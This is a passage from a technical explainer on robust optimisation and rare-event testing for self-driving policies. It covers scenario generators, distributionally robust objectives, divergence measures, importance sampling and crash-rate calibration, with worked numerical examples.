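# Robust optimisation over generated driving scenarios, and how the choice of scenario distribution decides what is guaranteed

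## Driving policies, scenario generators and three ways to score a policy

Robust optimisation over generated driving scenarios is a way to prepare self-driving software for dangerous traffic. A computer model, usually trained on recordings of real roads, produces traffic situations. Engineers then adjust the driving software until it copes with the bad ones, or try to prove a limit on how badly a finished program can do. They use generated traffic because recorded traffic is mostly uneventful. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a training method called ADV-0, aggressive lane changes appear in ordinary driving logs with "negligible frequency".

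Any claim that driving software is robust refers to a distribution over traffic situations, meaning which situations can occur and how probable each one is. Changing the distribution may change which program performs best. Researchers have proposed weighting situations by how often they occur on the road, guarding against every distribution close to a reference, letting an adversary target the software's weaknesses, and choosing situations from which the software can learn. These proposals share a few definitions.

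### Scenarios and driving policies

A scene is a snapshot of a road and everything on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, uses these definitions and describes scenarios at different levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left on a motorway". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, for instance a gap of 5 to 40 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 10 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every number, so a simulator can run it. The ranges may or may not come with probabilities, and most of the disagreements in this field are about what those probabilities should be. Below, a scenario $z$ means a concrete scenario, which consists of a road layout, a starting state and the behaviour of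 the other road users.

A driving policy $\pi$ is the program that turns what the car observes into steering, acceleration or a planned path, and the car it controls is the ego vehicle. In *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a policy whose inputs are sensor readings, navigation commands and the state of the vehicle, and whose outputs are steering, throttle and brake. Other policies output a path for the next few seconds and leave a separate controller to follow it. At each time step the *CAT* policy earns a reward

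$$R = d - \eta c,$$

where $d$ is the progress made towards the destination, $c$ is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets how heavily a collision counts. The sum of these rewards over a scenario is the return. The loss $\ell(\pi, z)$ is a cost to keep low, such as minus the return, or simply a crash indicator. If chance plays a part in the driving, $\ell(\pi,z)$ is the average over it.

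### One cut-in from a recorded log

In a cut-in, a nearby vehicle merges into the ego vehicle's lane and forces it to respond. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces each recorded cut-in to just two series of numbers, lateral position and forward speed, from data sampled 50 times a second.

The simplest way to reuse the recording is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The ego vehicle can still drive freely. In a closed-loop simulation, the program computes what the car would observe, the policy chooses an action, the vehicles move a little and the cycle repeats, so each action affects what happens next. *RECAST* (2026), for example, simulates 160 steps of 0.1 seconds in each run.

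A dangerous recorded scenario can become harmless in closed-loop simulation, where the policy under test drives the ego vehicle. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a cut-in in which a car in the left lane accelerates and moves over in front of the ego vehicle. The gap was 7 metres in the recorded data. When the Apollo driving software controlled the ego vehicle in simulation, the gap at the start of the manoeuvre was about 36 metres, because Apollo had detected the other car and slowed down. The difficulty of a recorded scenario therefore depends partly on the policy under test, and keeping the scenario difficult requires a way to steer the other car.

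That is one job of a scenario generator, a model that draws scenarios at random. Early traffic models followed rules. One of these, the Intelligent Driver Model, is still common for background cars and computes a driver's acceleration from speed and distance to the car ahead. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the later shift to models that learn from large collections of recorded driving. The traffic prior is the distribution such a model has learned, before any adversary changes it.

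Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, built cut-ins with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible data by removing the noise in stages. They trained it on nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,500 hours of human driving. To make a cut-in they chose a recorded scene with a car in the lane next to the ego vehicle and made that car the adversary. At every time step the model takes in the map and the recent movements of the vehicles, then produces a future path for the adversary in 20 denoising stages. Once the adversary comes within a set distance along the road, the late stages also push its path towards the middle of the ego vehicle's lane, by reducing

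$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{cut-in}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{\tau} \delta(k)^2,$$

where $\delta(k)$ is the sideways distance from the lane's centre line at point $k$ of a path with $\tau$ points. A controller turns the path into a motion that a real car could make, the ego vehicle responds, and the model plans the adversary's path again.

In idealised form this steering replaces the traffic prior $q$ with a new distribution

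$$p(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{-\beta \mathcal{E}(x)}$$

over paths $x$. At $\beta = 0$ the traffic is ordinary; as $\beta$ grows, cut-ins crowd out everything else. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion* notes the tension here: generators that optimise only for attack can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the attacks weak. Because this adversary reacts to the ego vehicle, its path is not known in advance. The scenario $z$ then has to mean the starting state, the rule by which the others react and the random draws that feed the rule, all fixed before the policy acts.

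Designers also set parts of the distribution by hand. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its policy in traffic that mixes log replay, Intelligent Driver Model cars and sudden braking by cars in front, which is rare in the logs. Each car ahead of the ego vehicle at the start has a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for emergency braking, and each candidate has a 5% chance of braking at every step, with five steps a second. About 2.8% of the cars ahead therefore brake hard within ten seconds.

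### The three objectives

Given a loss and some scenarios, there are three standard ways to say what the best policy is. The most familiar is to minimise average loss under one distribution $P$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(\pi, z)].$$

A more cautious designer drops the probabilities, fixes a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of scenarios and minimises the loss in the worst of them:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(\pi, z).$$

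Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities but admits doubt about them. It takes an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, a whole collection of distributions, and minimises the average loss under the worst member:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(\pi, z)].$$

(With infinitely many scenarios or distributions the maximum may not exist, and mathematicians write a supremum instead.)

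All three ways to score a policy are older than self-driving cars. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace average-loss problems to work by Beale and Dantzig in 1955, worst-case problems to Soyster in 1973, and distributionally robust problems to Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The survey motivates the distributionally robust approach by the weaknesses of the other two. Averaging assumes that the distribution is known exactly, and an optimiser tends to exploit any errors in it. Worst-case optimisation treats rare and common events alike, which can make it too conservative to use.

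The distributionally robust objective contains the other two as extremes. Suppose $\mathcal{P}$ holds a single distribution. The adversary then has nothing to choose, and what remains is the average loss. Now suppose $\mathcal{P}$ holds every distribution on $\mathcal{Z}$. An average can never exceed the largest value that goes into it, so no distribution gives a higher expected loss than the worst scenario does. The distribution that puts all its probability on the worst scenario reaches that value exactly. Hence

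$$\max_{P \text{ on } \mathcal{Z}} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(\pi,z)] = \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} \ell(\pi,z),$$

and the objective is the worst-case one.

Practical work lies in between. The usual ambiguity set is a ball around a reference distribution $\hat P$, often the traffic prior:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : D(P,\hat P) \le r\},$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $r$ is the radius. At $r=0$ only the reference is left. Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions*, who apply the idea to robot control, warn of trouble at both ends: a very broad set gives the adversary so much power that the optimisation is crippled, and a very tight one gives little robustness. The maximum over infinitely many distributions looks forbidding, though duality formulas often reduce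 it to a small problem.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

The choice of $D$ matters as much as the radius. For a finite list of scenarios, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P) = \sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $\hat P$ is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of each scenario's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $\hat P$. If $P$ gives any probability to a scenario that $\hat P$ excludes, the divergence is infinite.

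Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, which for a finite list comes to

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P) = \tfrac12 \sum_z |P(z)-\hat P(z)|.$$

Put more simply, it is the share of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability travels. Kuhn and colleagues picture the distributions as two piles of sand. A transport plan $\gamma$ says how much sand goes from each place to each other place, $d(z,\hat z)$ is the cost of moving one unit from $\hat z$ to $z$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that reshapes one pile into the other:

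$$W_1(P,\hat P) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat z)\sim\gamma}\,[d(z,\hat z)].$$

Take a world with only two scenarios. Under the reference, ordinary following has probability 0.98 and an aggressive cut-in 0.02. Under a harsher distribution the figures are 0.93 and 0.07. The total variation distance is 0.05, since that much probability has moved. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the harsher distribution from the reference is

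$$0.93\log\frac{0.93}{0.98} + 0.07\log\frac{0.07}{0.02} \approx -0.049 + 0.088 = 0.039.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.026, so the order matters. To compute the Wasserstein distance, we must first choose a distance between a cut-in and ordinary following. If we choose 10, the Wasserstein distance is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. If we choose 1, it is 0.05, the same as total variation. In general, total variation equals the Wasserstein distance when every two different scenarios are a distance of 1 apart.

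With more scenarios, the measures give different results. If 0.01 of probability is moved to a scenario the reference never produces, such as a car driving the wrong way down the motorway, the total variation distance is 0.01 but the KL divergence is infinite. A KL ball of any radius therefore excludes the wrong-way driver, and a policy optimised over that ball has no protection against one. A Wasserstein ball includes the wrong-way driver if its radius is large enough. Provided that $d$ reflects how much scenarios differ, shrinking the gap in a cut-in from 7 metres to 6 also adds less to the Wasserstein distance than turning quiet following into a head-on approach. KL divergence and total variation ignore how similar scenarios are.

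### Three policies in two scenarios

In the same two-scenario world, there are three hypothetical policies to choose from, with losses on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Policy A drives briskly and has no loss in ordinary following, but a loss of 0.5 in an aggressive cut-in. Policy B leaves more room and has a loss of 0.02 in ordinary following and 0.1 in the cut-in. Policy C drives very slowly and has a loss of 0.09 in both scenarios.

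| Policy | Loss in ordinary following | Loss in cut-in | Average under the reference | Worst average when 0.05 of probability may move | Worst single scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | **0.01** | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0216 | **0.0256** | 0.1 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.09** |

The best of the three policies changes with the distribution used to score them. Under the reference, A has an average loss of $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, easily the lowest. Now let an adversary choose any distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the reference. It raises the average losses of A and B most by moving 0.05 of probability to the cut-in, and it cannot change C's. A's average rises to $0.07\times0.5 = 0.035$, but B's rises only to $0.93\times0.02 + 0.07\times0.1 = 0.0256$, so B is best. If only the worst single scenario counts, C is best, with a loss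 of 0.09 against B's 0.1.

If the cut-in has probability $q$, the average losses are $0.5q$ for A, $0.02+0.08q$ for B and 0.09 for C. A is best until $q$ reaches about 0.048, B from there to 0.875, and C beyond that. In terms of the adversary's radius, A is best below about 0.028 and C above 0.855. The ranking is also sensitive to the estimate of $q$. If aggressive cut-ins make up 5% of traffic rather than 2%, B has a lower average loss than A even without an adversary.

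C's victory also shows what is odd about the worst-case objective. To save 0.01 in a rare event, it accepts a loss in ordinary driving more than four times B's. (If the set contains a crash that no policy can avoid, the worst case can no longer tell policies apart at all, which is one reason why some researchers score regret instead.)

Such reversals also occur with real planners. Pal and colleagues compared two planners in 25 nuPlan scenes, first without an adversary and then with one that combined a cut-in with hard braking. Without the adversary, their own planner scored 84.65 on nuPlan's 100-point scale and the older one scored 80.49. With it, their planner fell to 53.96 and the older one to 67.29. The rate of collisions in which the ego vehicle was at fault rose from 4% for both planners to 26% for theirs and 23% for the older one, so the older planner's advantage under the adversary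 is clear in the overall score but slight in the crash rate. They picked the scenes by hand and say they cannot rule out selection bias. The result is good evidence that rankings can flip, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

### Training a policy and certifying one

The outer part of each objective is the choice of policy. The robust objectives also have an inner part, in which an adversary chooses the scenario or distribution. Training works on both parts; ADV-0, for instance, alternates between updating an adversary to lower the policy's return and updating the policy against that adversary. The result is a policy and evidence of how it performed in tests.

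Training by imitation also requires a response to copy, and a generated scenario comes with no recorded human one. *RiskStage* (2026), which inserts a vehicle cutting in from the right into recorded camera scenes, supplies "pseudo-expert" paths covering the next three seconds. It draws them from the recorded drive, the Intelligent Driver Model and computed avoidance manoeuvres, and checks that they stay on the road.

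Certification starts from a finished policy, so the outer minimisation is no longer needed and the task is to prove an upper bound on the inner maximum. A certificate consists of a policy, a bound on its average loss and the set of distributions for which the bound holds. In the two-scenario world, B has a certificate that its average loss is at most 0.0256 for every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the reference. A has a certificate for the same set with a bound of 0.035, even though nobody designed A with an adversary in mind, because the validity of a bound doesn't depend on how the policy was designed.

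An imperfect adversary can be good enough to train a policy but not to certify one. Its search may have missed a worse scenario, so the harm it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. To save computing time, ADV-0 estimates how damaging each candidate attack would be from the ego vehicle's recent paths, without running the full simulation. In a test with 12,800 full simulations, the attacks chosen by this estimate left the policy with an average return of 29.9, while those chosen using the simulated results lowered it to 27.6. The estimate therefore understated the worst-case harm even among the candidates it considered.

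A correct certificate bounds the average loss only for distributions in its set. If aggressive cut-ins turn out to have probability 0.10, the distribution lies 0.08 from the reference, outside the ball of radius 0.05. B's average loss is then 0.028, which exceeds the certified bound of 0.0256 without contradicting the certificate.

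## Weighting scenarios by how often they happen on the road

A fleet of self-driving cars meets each kind of scenario about as often as it occurs on the road, and the fleet's total harm is the sum of the harm from those encounters. If the loss measures harm and the distribution matches real traffic, the policy with the lowest average loss does the least harm over many miles. Using any other weighting means accepting extra harm for some other goal. In the two-scenario world, for example, the slow policy C had the best worst case but nine times policy A's average loss.

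It is hard to draw conclusions about safety from tests that ignore how often scenarios happen. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, object that worst-case tests search for scenarios that defeat a controller regardless of how probable they are, so the results don't measure risk on real roads. No policy is safe in every scenario, because other drivers can cause a crash whatever the policy does. A tester who demands safety must therefore first exclude the crashes that were someone else's fault. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, argue that rules for assigning blame are subjective and can never be complete. Weighting scenarios by probability makes these rules unnecessary, because an unavoidable crash then counts only in proportion to its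 likelihood.

Frequency weights also keep attention on ordinary traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search for unusual situations could miss most of these crashes. Weighting by frequency also gives a crash rate per mile, which a regulator can compare with the rate for human drivers.

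The loss can depend on how severe a crash is. Zhao and colleagues also estimated an injury rate by giving each simulated crash a probability of moderate-to-fatal injury that rises with the speed difference at impact.

### Why plain sampling fails

Let $P_0$ be a model of ordinary traffic, which in the terms used so far is the traffic prior. O'Kelly and colleagues measure safety in a scenario by a number $f(z)$, the shortest time to collision during the run, and count the run as a failure if this falls to a threshold $\gamma$ or below. The failure probability is

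$$p = P_0\big(f(z)\le\gamma\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}\big[\mathbf 1\{f(z)\le\gamma\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the average-loss objective with failure as the loss. The policy enters through $f$, because its driving determines how close the vehicles come.

The obvious estimate is to draw $N$ scenarios from $P_0$, run the policy in each and report the share that fail. Its relative standard error is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(Np)}$, so a relative error of $\epsilon$ requires about

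$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

rollouts (a rollout is one simulated run). With $p$ at one in a million and $\epsilon$ at 10%, that is 100 million. The reason is easy to see: an accuracy of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, and each one costs a million rollouts. A tester who stops after the first million has a 37% chance of having seen no failure at all.

Road testing has the same problem. Human drivers have about 3 crashes per million miles, according to Michigan's crash records. A policy with the same crash rate would have to drive about 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes. Fatal crashes are much rarer, and Zhao and colleagues report that Americans drive nearly 100 million miles on average for each one.

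### Drawing risky scenarios and weighting them back

Importance sampling avoids this problem by simulating dangerous traffic more often than it occurs on the road, then correcting for the difference. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 is a hard cut-in, and the policy crashes in 1% of hard cut-ins and never otherwise. The failure probability is then one in a million.

1. Choose a riskier distribution $q$, for example one in which half of all scenarios are hard cut-ins.
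2. Draw 20,000 scenarios from $q$ and run the policy in each. About 10,000 will be hard cut-ins, and about 100 of those will end in a crash.
3. Give each rollout the weight $w(z) = P_0(z)/q(z)$. For a hard cut-in this is $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$.
4. Add up the weights of the crashes and divide by the number of rollouts: $100\times0.0002/20{,}000$, which is one in a million.

The relative error is again about 10%, for 20,000 rollouts instead of 100 million. In general the estimate is

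$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_0(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{f(z_i)\le\gamma\},\qquad z_i\sim q.$$

The weighted estimate is correct on average because the $q$ in the denominator cancels the $q$ used to sample the scenarios. This holds as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failing scenario that can occur under $P_0$.

The ideal $q$ is $P_0$ restricted to the failing scenarios. Every weight would then equal $p$, and a single rollout would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this $q$, because writing it down requires knowing $p$, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

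Zhao and colleagues came close in a simple case, an automated car following a human driver. They fitted a model of the lead car to 163,332 recorded car-following events. At each step, the model draws the lead car's next acceleration from a bell curve centred on a value that depends on its current speed and acceleration. For every moment at which a crash could happen, they computed the most probable sequence of accelerations that would cause one, and shifted the bell curves towards it. Plain simulation needed 430 million runs to estimate the crash rate as precisely as the shifted version did in 3,840. When they instead drew accelerations uniformly from a wide band, the estimate had still not settled after a million runs. In the crash sequences they found, the lead car speeds up and opens a gap, the automated car accelerates to close it, and the lead car brakes hard when the automated car is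 going too fast.

That calculation was possible because the car under test was a short set of linear equations. O'Kelly and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the policy is a neural network that the tester can run but not analyse. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with the ego vehicle and five others. To build $P_0$, they trained several networks to imitate drivers in video of highway traffic and fitted a bell-shaped distribution over the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer, so that each draw gives a slightly different style of driving. They also randomised the starting positions, angles and speeds.

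They used the cross-entropy method to find a good $q$. It begins with a batch of rollouts from $P_0$, takes the most dangerous 1% or so, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. The learned distribution boxed in the ego vehicle and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, far below Zhao and colleagues' factor of 100,000, and that comparison excludes the rollouts used to learn $q$. For a policy driving by lidar (laser range-finding), learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts. At the strictest threshold, a time to collision of 0.14 seconds, 100,000 rollouts from the learned distribution then gave a failure probability of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain rollouts gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14, so the gain in precision was modest.

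### Ways to fail that the sampler never visits

O'Kelly and colleagues also report a less reassuring result at a looser threshold of 0.19 seconds. The learned distribution gave 1.08 failures per thousand, with a standard error of 0.10, whereas a plain run of 1.3 million rollouts gave 1.33, with a standard error of 0.03. The gap is about two and a half standard errors. It may be chance, since they tried four thresholds, but the estimate would also tend to be too low if $q$ neglected some of the ways to fail.

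*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of error can stay hidden. In its example, a scenario is a single number $x$ drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails if $x$ is at least $\gamma$ or at most $-k\gamma$. The tester knows only about the upper end and centres $q$ on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.75$, the upper end has probability 0.00003 and the lower end, below $-3$, has probability 0.00135. Almost all of the risk is at the lower end, but a draw from $q$ lands there only about once in a trillion times. The tester reports a failure probability of 0.00003 with a small standard error, when the true probability is 44 times as high.

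The estimate is still unbiased, because if the one-in-a-trillion draw came up, it would carry a weight of nearly half a billion or more and restore the average. But a practical number of samples is very unlikely to include that draw.

A milder form of the problem appeared when Arief and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on a two-dimensional test case with two separate ways to fail. With a single bell curve as the sampling distribution, the method found only one. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two bell curves worked well, but choosing two requires a good guess at the number of ways to fail.

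An easy precaution is to draw a tenth of the scenarios from $P_0$, which keeps every weight at 10 or below. In the one-number example, 100,000 rollouts would then include about 13 failures at the lower end, enough to reveal the mistake. The precaution does little for a neglected failure that occurs once in a million scenarios. Arief and colleagues' own remedy is to learn a region that is sure to contain all the failures and estimate its probability, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. This assumes that if a scenario fails, every more extreme one fails too, which isn't always true of driving software, as the next test shows.

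### Matching simulated crashes to crash records

So far we have taken $P_0$ as given. Ordinary driving data contains almost no crashes, so a model trained on it may represent everyday traffic accurately but get the crash rate badly wrong. Recent work tries to correct the model with crash statistics.

Liu and colleagues do this by adding human error to simulated traffic. At every time step each vehicle has a small probability of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, and from this come dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. The error rates start from studies of crash causes, which attribute about 41% of crashes to failures of recognition and 33% to bad decisions. Calibration then scales the rate of each error $i$ by a factor $I_i$. If $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error $i$ to crashes of type $k$, and $R_k$ is the recorded frequency of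 that type, the factors solve

$$\min_{I}\;\sum_k\Big|\sum_i A_{k,i}I_i - R_k\Big|,\qquad 0.5<I_i<2.$$

This assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes, which is roughly true only for small changes. The method therefore limits $I_i$ and reruns the simulation after each adjustment.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report 2.93 crashes per million miles for simulated human traffic on a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The rate in five years of Michigan records was 3.00. The mix of crash types was also close to that of the city of Ann Arbor, partly because the simulation was fitted to crash types. This match is better evidence that the simulator can reproduce human crashes than that it can predict how people will behave around an automated car.

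They then drove Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, through this traffic for about 3,500 laps. At dangerous moments the simulator makes one nearby vehicle more likely to do something hazardous, and importance weights correct for this afterwards. The estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. With a crash every 330 miles, plain simulation could also have estimated the rate, but the weighting becomes necessary for policies with crash rates near the human rate. The simulator gave the software the true positions of all road users, so the estimate doesn't account for perception errors.

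The crashes have recognisable causes. When Autoware had the right of way at a roundabout, it slowed for vehicles pushing in only once they were in its path, and it hit several of them. In another fault, the car replanned its path around a slightly encroaching vehicle and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a more extreme encroachment would not necessarily have triggered it.

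The same framework includes a second test that hardly depends on how often scenarios occur. It resembles a driving-licence exam covering 14 skills, with test cases concentrated on the riskier situations for each skill. Autoware passed six, including the response to cut-ins, but collided in 71% of runs where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane and in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing. Liu and colleagues evidently do not consider a crash rate alone to be enough.

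CrashSim, presented in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), starts from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 urban driving scenes of 20 seconds each. A model that can read images and text uses a scene and American statistics on how often each type of crash occurs to pick a vehicle and a conflict that could plausibly develop. CrashSim then finds a similar crash in a small library of reconstructed real crashes, and uses that crash's timing and relative motion to guide a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving.

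The generated crashes resemble real ones in their mix of types and in how drivers respond beforehand. Over five broad categories, the total variation distance between generated and real crashes was 0.093, so about 9% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the records. Without the image-and-text model, the distance was 0.281. Drivers in real crashes spend 32% of the run-up in an emergency response such as braking. Drivers in CrashSim spent 22%, which fell to 12% when Peng and colleagues removed the library. Lane-change crashes remained too common because the original scenes contain many cars side by side.

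With this method Peng and colleagues built nuCrash, a collection of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five planners on it. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planner was 0.08 in ordinary nuScenes traffic and 0.58 on nuCrash. Such a collection is good for telling planners apart, but it does not give a crash rate, since it contains little of the uneventful driving that makes up most miles. Its weights also differ from road frequencies, because a conflict's share of human crashes depends on how often it arises multiplied by how often people fail to handle it. Software with weaknesses that human drivers don't have may therefore do better on nuCrash than on the road. Autoware, for instance, sometimes stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light.

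### When the traffic model is wrong

Call the true distribution of traffic $P^*$ and let $k(z) = P^*(z)/P_0(z)$, the factor by which the model understates scenario $z$. The true failure probability $p^*$ then satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{p} = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}\big[k(z)\,\big|\,\text{the policy fails in } z\big].$$

If the model understates the probability of every failing scenario by the same factor $k$, the estimated failure rate is too low by exactly that factor. Errors in the probabilities of scenarios that the policy handles well do not affect the estimate.

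In the earlier example, suppose hard cut-ins make up 5 scenarios in 10,000 rather than 1. The true failure probability is then 5 per million, but the tester reports 1 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. A hundred times more rollouts narrow the interval to between 0.98 and 1.02, which still excludes the true value, because the interval accounts only for the randomness of the simulation and not for errors in $P_0$. The two traffic models are only 0.0004 apart in total variation, so a general check of how well the model fits recorded driving could easily miss the difference.

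O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They consider a failure probability meaningful only to the extent that $P_0$ can be estimated, though the search still finds dangerous scenarios when $P_0$ is inaccurate. Comparisons between policies are more reliable than absolute failure rates. If two policies fail in the same sort of scenario, an error in $P_0$ changes both rates by about the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking may change if one policy fails in cut-ins and the other at roundabouts.

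Fortunately, testing another traffic model $P_1$ does not require new simulations. Whether the policy crashes in a given scenario has nothing to do with how probable the scenario is, so the old rollouts remain valid and only the weights change, from $P_0(z)/q(z)$ to $P_1(z)/q(z)$. In the example, each hard cut-in's weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.001 and the estimate becomes 5 per million. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) applies this to the question of how far the answer depends on the particular driving data collected. The method resamples the data many times, refits the traffic model to each resample and reweights the same rollouts every time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. It can't reveal an error that all the data share, such as a lack of recordings in snow. (A more cautious tester could look for the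 worst answer over all traffic models near $P_0$, as distributionally robust methods do.)

Reweighting has limits. If a few rollouts carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on those few. A common check is the effective sample size, here taken over the rollouts that failed:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted crashes is 100. If one of them weighs 100 times as much as each of the others, it falls to about 4, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 4 equally weighted crashes.

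Long scenarios make this much worse, because the weight of a scenario is a product with a factor for every random choice in it. Suppose that a driver's mean acceleration differs between $P_1$ and $q$ by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 160 steps. The effective sample size is then about a fifth of the number of rollouts. If the difference is three tenths, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of rollouts by a factor of nearly two million. This is a good reason to change the distribution as little as possible. Liu and colleagues change the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time and only at critical moments, so all the other factors equal 1. O'Kelly and colleagues let the cross-entropy method move the centre of each of the 404 network parameters by at most 0.01.

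A high effective sample size does not prove safety, because it describes only the failures that the sampler found, although a low one reliably indicates trouble. In Arief and colleagues' one-number example, the weights would look perfectly reasonable to the tester. The same difficulty arises when a traffic model $P_1$ contains scenarios that $q$ never produces, and the only remedy then is to simulate those scenarios.

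### Measuring volume instead of frequency

Some researchers conclude that frequencies are more trouble than they are worth. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, object that a crash rate is only as good as the data behind it, and that nobody can collect enough data on every manoeuvre in every kind of place. They propose to measure the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous,

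$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal D)}{\mathrm{vol}(\Omega)},$$

where $\Omega$ is the space of scenarios within chosen limits and $\mathcal D$ is the part in which the time to collision falls below a threshold. Every scenario counts equally. The method needs no traffic data, and dangerous scenarios are no longer rare.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that the two approaches rank highly automated vehicles in nearly the same way. The differences between two cars' crash rates and between their volumes both depend only on scenarios in which one car is safe and the other is not. The rankings therefore agree if those scenarios are about equally probable. Zhou and colleagues expect this for good cars, which differ only in unusual borderline cases. But one unusual event can be a hundred times more frequent than another, so this is an assumption about traffic, and checking it would require the data that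 the method is meant to avoid.

The more basic reply is that volume depends on how one describes the scenarios. Consider a cut-in with a gap between 5 and 40 metres, at a fixed speed difference. Policy X fails if the gap is under 10 metres, and Policy Y, which has a tracking fault, fails if it is over 32 metres. One tester spreads scenarios evenly over the gap, while another spreads them evenly over the braking needed to avoid a collision, which is inversely proportional to the gap.

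| Scenarios spread evenly over | Share in which X fails | Share in which Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 14% | 23% |
| Braking needed | 57% | 4% |

The first tester finds X safer and the second finds Y safer, although both compare the same policies over the same set of possible cut-ins. The limits also affect the result, because X's share drops to 5% if the first tester extends the range of gaps to 100 metres.

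Zhou and colleagues' results show this dependence. For a standard car-following controller, the dangerous share rose from 3.6% with scenarios one step (0.2 seconds) long to 17.2% with scenarios of 5 seconds. They also ranked six production cars by their adaptive cruise control, and the top car's fitted controller had the shortest desired time gap, under half a second. That controller responds strongly to differences in speed and hardly at all to distance. The test drew both cars' speeds from the whole range between 0 and 40 metres per second, so large speed differences were common, although they are uncommon when one car has been following another for some time. This favours a controller that responds mainly to speed differences, so the car might rank lower in real traffic.

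Volume is still a reasonable stopgap where no traffic data exist, provided that all cars are tested with the same parameters and limits. But spreading scenarios evenly is also a choice of $P_0$. Road data can show that a frequency model is wrong, while the volume method has no comparable way to correct its weights.

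## Guarding against every distribution near a reference

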